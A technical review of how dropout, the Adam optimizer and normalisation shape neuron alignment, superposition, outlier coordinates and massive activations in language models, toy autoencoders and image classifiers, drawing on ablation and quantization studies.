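The choice of regularisation method could affect what a single coordinate or neuron represents, even in models that resist overfitting equally well. Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction, and masking an input token replaces its whole vector. Both work the same way if we rotate the residual stream, so neither gives the stream's coordinates a special role. Residual dropout does, because it zeroes coordinates separately, and neuron dropout favours spreading features over many neurons.

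### Fine-tuning can add dropout to a model that never had it

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes through a small dataset, so overfitting is a risk again. Shazeer pretrained his models for 524,288 steps without dropout, then fine-tuned them for 131,072 steps with a dropout rate of 0.1 on the layer outputs, the attention probabilities and the MLP hidden units. Their neurons were therefore randomly dropped only during fine-tuning.

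Liu and colleagues argue against dropout in single-epoch pretraining, but they too used it for fine-tuning, explaining that they fine-tuned on the question-answering dataset for more than one epoch. Komatsuzaki was less convinced that fine-tuning needs dropout. He pointed out that BERT's developers recommended only a few epochs, and that a better pretrained model should need fewer steps to learn the new task.

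So a fine-tuned model may have been trained with dropout even if its base model wasn't. Nobody seems to know how much a short period of dropout at the end of training changes what neurons represent. For questions about dropout, it would be safer to study the base model or to find out how the developers did the fine-tuning.

### Before assuming that a model had no dropout

A model's age doesn't reliably indicate whether it was trained with dropout, as OPT shows. Its architecture doesn't either, since Xu and colleagues used dropout to train models with a Llama-style design. The best evidence is a training configuration or a clear statement from the developers. A configuration for running the model is much weaker evidence.

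If the developers did use dropout, then to judge what it might have done we need to know the rate, where the mask acted, and whether the rate applied to all of pretraining, part of it or only fine-tuning.

Even when the dropout settings are known, comparing an older model with a newer one won't isolate the effect of dropout, because developers stopped using it as they moved from training on the same text many times to training on it about once. GPT-2 and Pythia probably differ in both dropout and repetition, as well as in data and architecture. If GPT-2's neurons are easier to understand, or its components easier to remove, the cause could be dropout, but it could equally be that GPT-2 was trained on the same web pages 20 times or more.

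## Toy autoencoders trained with dropout

Residual dropout treats the coordinates of the residual stream differently from other directions, but it doesn't necessarily follow that features end up lying along those coordinates. This is easiest to check in a network small enough that we can plot every feature it learns. In a list of concrete open problems, *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested adding dropout to the toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, and checking whether its features became more or less aligned with the axes.

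Two forum posts report experiments on toy autoencoders trained with dropout. In both, heavy dropout aligned features with the axes and generally reduced superposition. But in one, low dropout rates moved features away from the axes. This result matters because the usual rate in language models was only 0.1.

### A network with no special axes

Nanda calls this network the ReLU output model. As before, it compresses the features x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and reconstructs them as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Since the same matrix compresses and reconstructs, we can rotate every direction at once by replacing W with OW, where O is any rotation. OᵀO is the identity matrix, so the output doesn't change:

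ReLU((OW)ᵀ(OW)x + b) = ReLU(WᵀOᵀOWx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, which is determined by the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them. The loss can therefore be lower for a pentagon than for a square, but it is the same for every orientation of the pentagon.

Dropout on h inserts a mask D between Wᵀ and W, giving ReLU(WᵀDWx + b). As in GPT-2's residual stream, the mask doesn't commute with most rotations, so rotating h can change the training loss.

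The hidden vector is a better model of the residual stream than of MLP neurons, because it has no activation function. When Nanda added a ReLU to it, the network learned offsets so large that the ReLU was always on, so the layer was still linear.

### Low and high rates had opposite effects

One experiment examined how the features were oriented in a large number of trained networks. Because all the features were equally important, the direction of any feature a network represented would indicate how the whole arrangement was turned. The author took the longest feature vector from each network, scaled it to length 1 and plotted it.

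With two hidden units and no dropout, the directions were spread evenly around a circle, as expected from the symmetry. When the author added dropout, with each feature present in 20% of inputs, the directions avoided the axes at low dropout rates and gathered on them at rates above about 50%. Directions in larger hidden layers also aligned with the axes at high rates. A commenter found that kurtosis, a statistic used to detect special axes, also rose with the dropout rate.

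The low-rate result shows that axes can be special without features aligning with them. The feature directions no longer fall evenly around the circle, which makes the axes special, but a typical feature is further from an axis than a random direction would be. Reading one coordinate at a time would therefore work worse than in a network without dropout.

When features were present in most inputs, the effect of dropout on orientation disappeared or became much weaker. The author couldn't explain this. Rare features are probably more relevant to language models, because most properties of text are absent from most passages.

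### Heavy dropout left fewer features

The other experiment, *Superposition and Dropout*, was a research hackathon project. It used a dropout rate of 0.4 and gave the features unequal importance. With five features and two hidden units, networks without dropout again arranged the rarest features in a pentagon. Networks with dropout formed at most two pairs of opposite directions, which lay along the axes.

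Dropout might break up the pentagon because it can make one feature look like another. Suppose one feature points at 0 degrees, in direction (1, 0), and its neighbour at 72 degrees, in direction (0.31, 0.95). If the neighbour is active and dropout removes its second coordinate, (0.31, 0) is left, ignoring rescaling. Projecting this onto the two directions gives an output of 0.31 for the inactive feature and only 0.10 for the active one. If the features instead lie in opposite pairs along the axes, dropout can erase a feature but can't make it look like another.

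The same pattern appeared with 20 features and five hidden units, at least when features were rare. When features were common and differed in importance, dropout instead led the network to represent the less important ones weakly, which slightly increased superposition. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced superposition.

*Superposition and Dropout* also measures hidden dimensions per feature by dividing the number of hidden units by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Dropout raised this number, but some of the increase may come from shorter directions, even if the network represents just as many features. For example, four features of length 1 in two dimensions give 2/4 = 0.5. In the simplest case, a dropout rate of 0.4 reduces the best squared length from 1 to 0.6, and the same four directions then give 2/2.4 = 0.83. The plots, which show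 pairs where there had been a pentagon, are better evidence.

Dropout also made the reconstructions worse. Lowering the rate to 0.15 gave an intermediate result for both reconstruction and superposition, and training for longer didn't close the gap. A network without dropout, trained only until it performed as well as the dropout network, still had much more superposition, so the networks with dropout weren't simply at an earlier stage of training.

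We should expect dropout to worsen reconstruction when the data contain no noise. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) studies a small network that learns to imitate another one, and finds that the best dropout rate is close to zero when the training labels are free of noise. The forum experiments used synthetic inputs, and the correct output was always the input itself, so there was no label noise for dropout to reduce the effect of.

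Alignment appears at a dropout rate of 0.4 in one post but only above about 0.5 in the other. The difference in feature importance may explain this, but neither author varied importance and rate together.

### Squared error favours spreading a single feature

Dropout's effect on squared error is easy to calculate if we leave out the ReLU. Let wᵢ be the vector of weights from hidden unit i to the outputs. Without dropout, the output is y = Σ hᵢwᵢ. With dropout, it is

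ỹ = Σ (mᵢ/(1 − p)) hᵢwᵢ

Each factor mᵢ/(1 − p) has an average of 1 and a variance of p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the errors from different units don't add up in any systematic way, and for a target t the expected squared error is

E‖t − ỹ‖² = ‖t − y‖² + p/(1 − p) × Σ hᵢ²‖wᵢ‖²

The second term is the loss that dropout adds. It has the same form as the penalty Srivastava and colleagues derived for dropout on the inputs to a linear regression.

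Now suppose there is only one feature, with strength 1, along a direction u of length 1, and that the network reads it out along the same direction. Then hᵢ and wᵢ both equal uᵢ, and the cost is

p/(1 − p) × Σ uᵢ⁴

The sum is 1 if u lies along an axis, and d × 1/d² = 1/d if u is spread evenly over d coordinates, since each uᵢ² is then 1/d. For p = 0.1 and the 768 coordinates of the smallest GPT-2, the penalty is about 0.11 on an axis and 0.00014 when u is spread evenly, so this term strongly favours spreading.

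Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out what this penalty does to a whole linear autoencoder. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which turns the penalty into

p/(1 − p) × Σ‖uᵢ‖⁴

where uᵢ now stands for all the weights attached to hidden unit i. They proved that in every best solution these weight vectors have the same length. A suitable rotation can always make the lengths equal without changing what the network computes, so a solution with unequal lengths can always be improved. With one feature and two hidden units, the best solutions lie on the diagonals. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the lowest possible loss is about 0.053 there, compared with 0.10 on an axis.

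The theorem is about how much work each unit does, so spreading features out reduces the penalty when some units would otherwise do less than others, for example because there are fewer features than units. With two equally strong features and two units, however, giving each feature its own unit already makes the lengths equal. Putting both features on the diagonals also makes them equal, and the penalty is the same, which is why squared error did not favour either arrangement in the earlier two-feature example.

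The orientations can remain tied even with the ReLU. One example has four equally strong features in two opposite pairs at right angles, with zero offsets b and only one feature active at a time. When dropout removes one coordinate, the active feature's output is too low and the output for one of its neighbours may be above zero. The total squared error, averaged over the dropout masks, is the same at every orientation, whatever the dropout rate. The preferences in the forum experiments must therefore come from something this example leaves out, such as learned offsets, several features being active at once, or other arrangements of the features.

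The question has no theoretical answer yet. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to linear networks with many layers, but leaves open how the penalty changes with nonlinear activation functions.

### The chance of escaping dropout favours the axes

*Superposition and Dropout* suggests a different argument. A feature spread over n units escapes dropout completely only if the mask keeps all n of them, which has probability

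(1 − p)ⁿ

The more units a feature uses, the more likely dropout is to disturb it. At p = 0.1, the chance that dropout removes none of a feature's units is 0.90 for a feature on one unit and about 0.35 for a feature on ten. The author tentatively suggests that this is why dropout reduces superposition, since overlapping features tend to use several units each. It also favours putting each feature on its own unit.

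The two arguments conflict because they use different measures of damage. Under the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, losing one unit out of ten is as bad as losing the whole feature, whereas squared error depends on how much is lost. At p = 0.1, a feature spread evenly over ten units loses at most two of them about 93% of the time, and its reading then stays between 0.89 and 1.11. Its reading falls below 0.5 less than 0.02% of the time, while a feature on a single unit falls to zero 10% of the time.

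The (1 − p)ⁿ argument is therefore most useful when even a small disturbance makes a feature unreadable, which can happen when features are packed tightly into a few dimensions, as in the pentagon. Dropout changes only the length of a feature that lies on an axis, but it also changes the direction of any other feature, which in a crowded space can make it look like a different one. *Superposition and Dropout* also notes, in a reply by its author, that variation in a feature's direction limits how tightly the features can be packed.

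The squared-error argument is more useful when there is spare room or when later layers can tolerate small errors, which may be closer to the situation in a hidden layer with hundreds of units. Suppose 768 features point in directions at right angles to one another, each spread evenly over 768 coordinates, and only one feature is active, at strength 1. With p = 0.1, dropout adds an error of about 0.012 to the reading of each feature. The total squared error is 0.11, the same as for a feature on an axis, but it is spread across hundreds of tiny errors. Subtracting 0.05 from every reading and applying ReLU would remove nearly all the false readings and reduce the total squared error to about 0.003. This correction can't restore a feature on an axis once dropout has erased it.

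There is no such benefit in two dimensions. If a feature on the diagonal loses one coordinate, one neighbour's readout is 0.56 at p = 0.1, and a threshold high enough to remove that interference would also badly distort the real feature. A network with two or five hidden units could therefore favour aligning features with the axes when a wider one would favour spreading them across units.

The 768-unit example favours spreading, though. The small errors grow with the number of active features, and with 20 active at once they would typically be about 0.054, too large for a threshold of 0.05. A language model also has many more features than coordinates, so the feature directions overlap even before dropout adds noise.

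There is separate evidence that large versions of the toy model work differently from small ones. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) analysed the autoencoder with a very large number of interchangeable features. They found that the trained network's behaviour depends on its individual weights only through large-scale statistics. Pentagons and opposite pairs are therefore a poor guide to such a network, and a plot of one feature's direction in a two-unit network may be too.

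### Redundancy and superposition can move in opposite directions

Theory and experiments from outside the forums give some support to the idea that dropout spreads information out. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) treat a network as a noisy communication channel. If each of N layers drops a fraction D of its units and the representation has no redundancy, the fraction of information that gets through is about (1 − D)ᴺ. With redundancy, the network can correct errors along the way, and about 1 − D gets through regardless of the number of layers. For 12 layers and a dropout rate of 0.1, about 28% of the information gets through without redundancy, compared with about 90% with it.

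This formula looks like the one for a feature escaping dropout, but its exponent is the number of layers, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. Losses that build up from layer to layer favour spreading features over many neurons.

Marshall and Kirchner tested the idea on image autoencoders trained with different dropout rates. They measured how much of the variation in a layer's activations lay along its few strongest directions. With more dropout, the activations were generally more concentrated in those directions, which is a sign of redundancy. But rotating the activations doesn't change this measurement, so it can't show whether features lie along the neurons' axes. A network that spreads features across neurons could produce the same result as one that has several copies of each aligned feature.

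Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found fewer features in small MLPs trained with dropout. We might have expected more superposition, because if dropout makes features use more neurons, more features would share each neuron. They trained the MLPs on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. The hidden layers had 16 to 128 units, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9.

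To count features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to split a layer's activations into separate features. They then calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 when four features have equal shares of the activation, and about 1.2 when one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Dropout steadily reduced F, by up to 50%, and the fall was sharpest in narrow networks.

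Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature takes up more neurons when the network has to work despite dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. More neurons could then respond to several features, even with fewer features in total. This would explain how dropout can increase redundancy, as Marshall and Kirchner argue, while reducing superposition, as in the forum experiments. The evidence is still weak. Bereska and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and accuracy fell along with the feature count, so some features may be missing because the network never learned the task well.

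Noise can also make neurons respond to several features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, as *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 paper by Lecomte and colleagues, shows. The random starting weights may assign two features to the same neuron by chance, and training can strengthen the overlap. The paper identifies regularization and noise in the neurons as among the causes. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, finding a neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't show why it does. If dropout gave a network more such neurons, that wouldn't be evidence of more superposition.

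### What the toys suggest about a rate of 0.1

The toy experiments are good evidence that dropout can make axes special, because one clear example is enough to show that this is possible and the symmetry argument explains how it happens. They are much weaker evidence that dropout aligned features in language models. The alignment appeared at dropout rates of 0.4 and above, at least four times the usual rate in language models, and the only low-rate result about orientation is evidence against alignment. *Superposition and Dropout* reports a run at 0.15 but describes its effect on performance and superposition, not alignment.

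GPT-2's residual dropout was also gentler than dropout on the toy's hidden vector, even at the same rate. In the toy, dropping a coordinate erases its whole value. In the smallest GPT-2, each final coordinate is a sum of 25 terms, and dropout acts on each term separately. If those terms were all equal, the variance of the noise in their sum would be only 1/25 of what a single mask would cause. The noise reduction is smaller for a feature that comes mostly from one layer, because that layer's mask can still remove most of the feature's contribution to a coordinate.

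The experiments are even less useful for MLP neurons, because their activation function already gives them special axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) shows that an activation function can align representations with particular axes without dropout. In a small image network, the activation function acted along axes that didn't match the individual neurons. After training, the network's representations clustered around those axes instead of the neurons' own. If a language model's neurons have clear meanings, dropout on the residual stream isn't needed to explain them.

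A better toy experiment, which nobody seems to have published, would use hundreds of hidden units, many more features than units, and dropout rates between 0 and 0.2. It would measure alignment separately from superposition. It would also need to compare a mask on the whole hidden vector with separate masks on the terms that make it up.

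## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Some residual-stream coordinates seem to remain distinct from the rest even without dropout. Llama models, which were probably pretrained without it, still have *outlier coordinates*, whose values are many times larger than those of other coordinates. The Adam optimizer seems to be the main cause. At the usual rate of 0.1, dropout seems neither to create outlier coordinates nor to stop a model from depending on them.

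### The kurtosis test

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large language models reached values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know why the large values fell on particular coordinates. They ran a 200-million-parameter model on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever went above 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280.

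Without a privileged basis, such outliers would be very unlikely. In a 1280-dimensional residual stream, a feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its strength to a typical coordinate, so even a very strong feature should produce many moderate values rather than one enormous one.

Counting values above 6 depends on an arbitrary threshold, so the team also used kurtosis, which measures how much of a set of numbers' variation comes from a few extreme values. For a vector x with d coordinates and average μ, it is

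K = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]²

The coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so a model with no privileged basis should score about 3.

If we draw 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and change one of them to 20, the kurtosis rises from about 3 to about 83. Rotating the vector at random then spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, changing a typical one by about 0.6, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The real model's activations likewise had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

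A high kurtosis is good evidence of special axes, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out. Suppose training spread every feature evenly over the coordinates, which dropout sometimes favours. The axes would be special, because no feature would line up with one, but the sum of many such features would still look like a normal distribution. The test can therefore show whether dropout creates outliers, but it could miss a subtler effect like this.

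### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues first suspected layer normalisation of causing the outliers, because it depends slightly on the choice of basis. They replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the average and has a single scaling factor for the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

The team also suspected rounding as a possible cause. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so adding a small number to a very large one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping its largest features in separate coordinates. But when the team rotated a trained model's residual stream and adjusted its weights to match, the loss of about 3.02 hardly changed. Retraining the model from different random starting weights changed the loss much more.

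Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in:

- In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same fixed rotation when it read from the residual stream, and reversed it when it wrote back. All the layers worked in one set of axes while the stream used another.
- In the "independent rotations" model, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

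Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the team examined the activations in the layers' own axes. With independent rotations, only slight traces remained, mostly in early layers. The outliers seem to build up when many layers work in the same axes, and a model can perform well without them.

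This left Adam as the strongest remaining influence that treats the coordinates separately. The team only tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, because they hadn't trained a model with a different optimizer.

The paper doesn't include dropout among the possible causes, and it isn't known whether its models were trained with it. They probably weren't, because residual dropout zeroes coordinates individually and would have been an obvious suspect. If they were, the rotation tests provide evidence about dropout only if its mask was applied to the rotated stream, where it evidently produced no outliers. A mask applied to a layer's output before the rotation would have used the same axes as Adam, so the tests couldn't have distinguished dropout's effect from Adam's.

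### Changing the optimizer

Adam adjusts the size of each weight's updates using that weight's own history. It changes a weight w by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient (the direction and steepness of the slope of the loss), v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (2, 0). Adam's first step moves the first weight by η and doesn't change the second. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient is about (1.41, 1.41), and Adam moves both weights by η, a step 1.41 times as long. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simpler method that Adam builds on, takes a step proportional to the gradient, so rotating the problem only rotates the step.

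In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caples and Neuhaus reported training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum (which averages gradients over time but treats all directions alike). Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, went above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. The two models reached the same loss, though SGD took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference in kurtosis isn't just a matter of one model being worse.

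The paper doesn't mention dropout either, but its result is useful as long as both runs used the same dropout setting. If neither run used dropout, outliers can form without it. If both did, dropout wasn't enough to produce outliers under SGD.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters with several optimizers, including their own, OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. This keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes without tying them to the model's own coordinates. In the results below, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

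| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (like Adam, but without averaging the gradient itself) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity, which is strong evidence that Adam's use of the model's own axes contributes to them. The result also held in a 1.4-billion-parameter model that combined OrthoAdam with a change to attention. Its kurtosis, excluding the first token, was 3.0, compared with 351.9 for the standard version.

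Besides Adam, the scaling factors in normalisation layers can also privilege the axes. All five models in the table had a single scaling factor in their normalisation, and a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little attention to every token. When Kaul and colleagues put ordinary layer normalisation back, which has a separate scaling factor for each coordinate, kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 188.4. With Llama's normalisation, which also has a factor for each coordinate, it rose to 380.9. In a finished model, we can fold these factors into the next layer's weights, but during training they are separate parameters tied to individual coordinates. This fits with Elhage and colleagues' finding that outliers survive without these factors, because Adam can produce outliers on its own.

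Putting the ordinary softmax back also raised kurtosis, to 323.0. Most of this probably came from the first token. In a longer run with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam lowered kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 on later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first. The modified softmax alone greatly reduced kurtosis on the first token and left it about the same on the others. So there seem to be two kinds of outlier, one mainly due to the optimizer and the other mainly due to attention.

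Research cited in *S2D* (2026) also supports the link with Adam, connecting outliers to large adaptive learning rates and finding fewer of them when the optimizer is less adaptive. Whether Adam benefits from the model's axes is more disputed. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that Adam trains transformers less well when the parameter space is randomly rotated, whereas the rotations in the Anthropic and OrthoAdam experiments did little or no harm. The kind of rotation may matter, since Anthropic's team rotated only the residual stream and OrthoAdam rotates each parameter matrix separately.

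If Adam is the main cause, changing the optimizer could remove the outlier coordinates, which removing dropout didn't do. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a simple model, the product of two matrices, and finds that Adam and RMSProp depend on the choice of basis while gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo don't. It would be worth measuring kurtosis again in a model trained with Muon before assuming that its coordinates are special.

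A coordinate can be special without being meaningful. Kaul and colleagues found the same outlier coordinates whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates don't represent anything in the text. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by a sparse autoencoder do align with outlier coordinates, but don't present that evidence.

### Varying only the dropout rate

The best evidence on dropout itself comes from research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Outliers make this difficult. With 8-bit integers, if the largest value in a vector is 1.27, the stored values can be 0.01 apart. If the largest is 127, they have to be 1 apart, and most of the smaller values round to zero.

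Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. In one set of runs they varied residual dropout, with none on the embeddings. They then tested each model on eight tasks before and after converting its weights and activations to 8-bit integers. They also counted outlier coordinates, defined as those that were often more than four standard deviations above the average:

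| Dropout rate | Average score before | Average score after | Average change per task | Outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.32% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.31% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.27% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.57% | 1 |

Dropout at a rate of 0.1 affected neither the damage from quantization nor the number of outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that more dropout made models more sensitive to quantization, but that trend depends on the two higher rates, and the model trained at 0.8 was already poor before quantization. The differences are also small, given that each rate was run only once. In the same study, training with very weak weight decay and no limit on gradient size led to a loss of 1.36%, and combining weak weight decay with a less robust 16-bit number format led to a loss of 1.73%.

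Meta's OPT-66B, which was trained with dropout, lost about 42% of its performance on three of the tasks after quantization, while a 52-billion-parameter model that Ahmadian and colleagues trained without dropout lost almost nothing. This comparison doesn't establish that dropout caused the loss, because OPT also used the less robust number format, and the matched runs show no effect at OPT's dropout rate of 0.1.

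The outlier counts are less reliable than the task scores. Under Dettmers's original definition, none of the 6-billion-parameter models had outliers, and the team found no clear relation between its outlier counts and quantization damage. All the runs used a version of Adam, so the study doesn't test what dropout would do with other optimizers. The team also didn't delete the outlier coordinates to test whether dropout made the models less dependent on them.

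### Deleting coordinates from BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT copes with the loss of almost any one or two of its 768 residual-stream coordinates except the outliers. We might expect it to cope without the outliers too, because it had a dropout rate of 0.1 and dropout was meant to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one unit.

BERT normalises the residual stream at the end of each layer, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for coordinates whose scale and offset were both unusually large or small in at least half the layers. The standard BERT-base model had two, coordinates 308 and 381. They set the scale and offset of both coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which makes these coordinates zero at the end of every layer.

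Deleting coordinate 308 raised BERT's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 3.33. Deleting both outlier coordinates raised it to 4.53, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 93. Deleting two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31. The effect was larger in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, where deleting two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

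Deleting both outliers after fine-tuning also worsened BERT's performance on every language task tested. On MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. Deleting the outliers before fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. BERT could apparently learn the task without these coordinates, even though it depended on them if they were present during fine-tuning.

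The positions of the outlier coordinates appear arbitrary. Two published versions of BERT-base have the same design, but their outliers are in different coordinates and have different signs.

Deleting an outlier did much less harm in GPT-2. Removing one coordinate from the 770-million-parameter version raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, although removing six together multiplied its perplexity by more than 300. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 was more robust because it was larger. They also used a different method for GPT-2. Because it doesn't normalise the stream after each layer, they removed only what the MLP layers wrote to the coordinate and left the contributions from the embeddings and attention layers.

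### Why dropout didn't prevent this

BERT's training did not prepare it for the loss of a whole coordinate, because dropout could set one to zero only at the embeddings, before the first layer. Within the layers, residual dropout leaves earlier layers' contributions in place. Normalisation comes after dropout, so it adds its learned offset even when dropout has removed the current layer's contribution.

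BERT could therefore come to depend on a large, constant offset without dropout doing much to discourage it. If dropout had masked the whole residual stream after every normalisation step, as it masks the hidden vector in the toy autoencoders, it would have zeroed coordinate 308 one time in ten at each layer. Training would then have more strongly favoured a backup for that coordinate.

Even a mask in the right place wouldn't have guaranteed robustness. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a coordinate is present 90% of the time, so training may favour a model that makes an occasional large error but predicts better the rest of the time. Removing a coordinate from every layer and every token is also a much bigger disruption than dropping it at random.

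These results don't show how much BERT depended on any single neuron, which its dropout never masked.

### Deleting single activations from Llama

Llama models can be even more sensitive. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies individual values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than typical. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These massive activations appear only in two coordinates, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

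Massive activations differ from ordinary outlier coordinates, which have large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained a massive activation. Massive activations look more like the first-token outliers that Kaul and colleagues reduced by changing the softmax.

Setting four massive activations to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the two massive activations raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729 and cut accuracy from 71.94% to 37.50%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not hurt performance.

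Converting the perplexities to losses makes it easier to see these results beside those for BERT and GPT-2:

| Model | Pretraining dropout | What was set to zero | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.1 | One coordinate, at the end of every layer | 2.30 | 3.33 |
| BERT-base | 0.1 | Two coordinates, at the end of every layer | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| GPT-2 (770 million parameters) | Probably 0.1 | MLP contributions to one coordinate | 3.0 | 3.2 |
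| LLaMA2-7B | Not reported, probably 0 | Four activations at one layer | 1.70 | Infinite |
| LLaMA2-13B | Not reported, probably 0 | Two activations at one layer | 1.59 | 8.65 |

Llama lost more from a smaller deletion, as we'd expect if dropout had partly protected the older models. The table shows that models trained with and without dropout depend heavily on a few values. It can't show whether dropout reduced that dependence, because the models also differ in size, design, training data and prediction task, and the researchers deleted different things.

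Zeroing the massive activations also makes Llama look more fragile than it is. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their average values instead, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these activations but barely uses their variation from one input to the next, so zeroing them tells us little about where it stores information about the text. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't try average values in BERT, so we don't know whether its outliers also act mostly as constants.

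These constants control attention in Llama. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Massive activations draw the unneeded attention to a few tokens, whose contribution is then nearly the same at every position. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head to serve the same purpose. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

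The published GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token. It was probably trained with dropout at 0.1, and if so, that wasn't enough to prevent them. The results from deleting massive activations come mainly from LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) points out, and they may not hold for every model with massive activations.

### Single weights

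*House of Cards* (2024) reports that massive activations in Llama-3-8B start in the hidden units of a single MLP layer before they reach the residual stream. A few weights in one layer could therefore produce values that the whole model depends on. Yu and colleagues called such weights "super weights" and found them mostly in Llama-type models and OLMo, an open model family.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeats their deletion test on ten models. It confirms that the weights are critical in OLMo, but finds that deleting the largest candidates has no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. The size of the weights doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen's largest reach 1.20 and those of the smaller OLMo model only 0.83.

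Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 came out long after most developers had stopped using dropout, so they were probably pretrained without it. If so, training without dropout doesn't always leave a model dependent on its largest weights. But the test covered only the largest weights, so either model could still depend on a smaller one.

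## Image classifiers trained with and without dropout

Image classifiers are a better test than GPT-2 or BERT of what dropout does to individual units, because in some of them dropout set hidden units to zero, and researchers have trained nearly identical networks with different dropout settings. Dropout applied to a layer's own units left fewer of them with recognisable meanings, while dropout applied only to later layers mainly changed what the layer's units responded to.

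### Scoring a unit against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to count the units that respond to something a person could name. They mostly used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional unit applies the same filter at every position in an image, so its output is a map of activations instead of a single number. Each unit in a fully connected layer, as in a transformer's MLP, computes one number from all the outputs of the previous layer.

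The team collected images labelled with about 1,200 concepts, including objects, textures, colours and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They scored each unit in three steps:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds only 0.5% of the time, over all positions in all the images.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image, and mark the region above that level.
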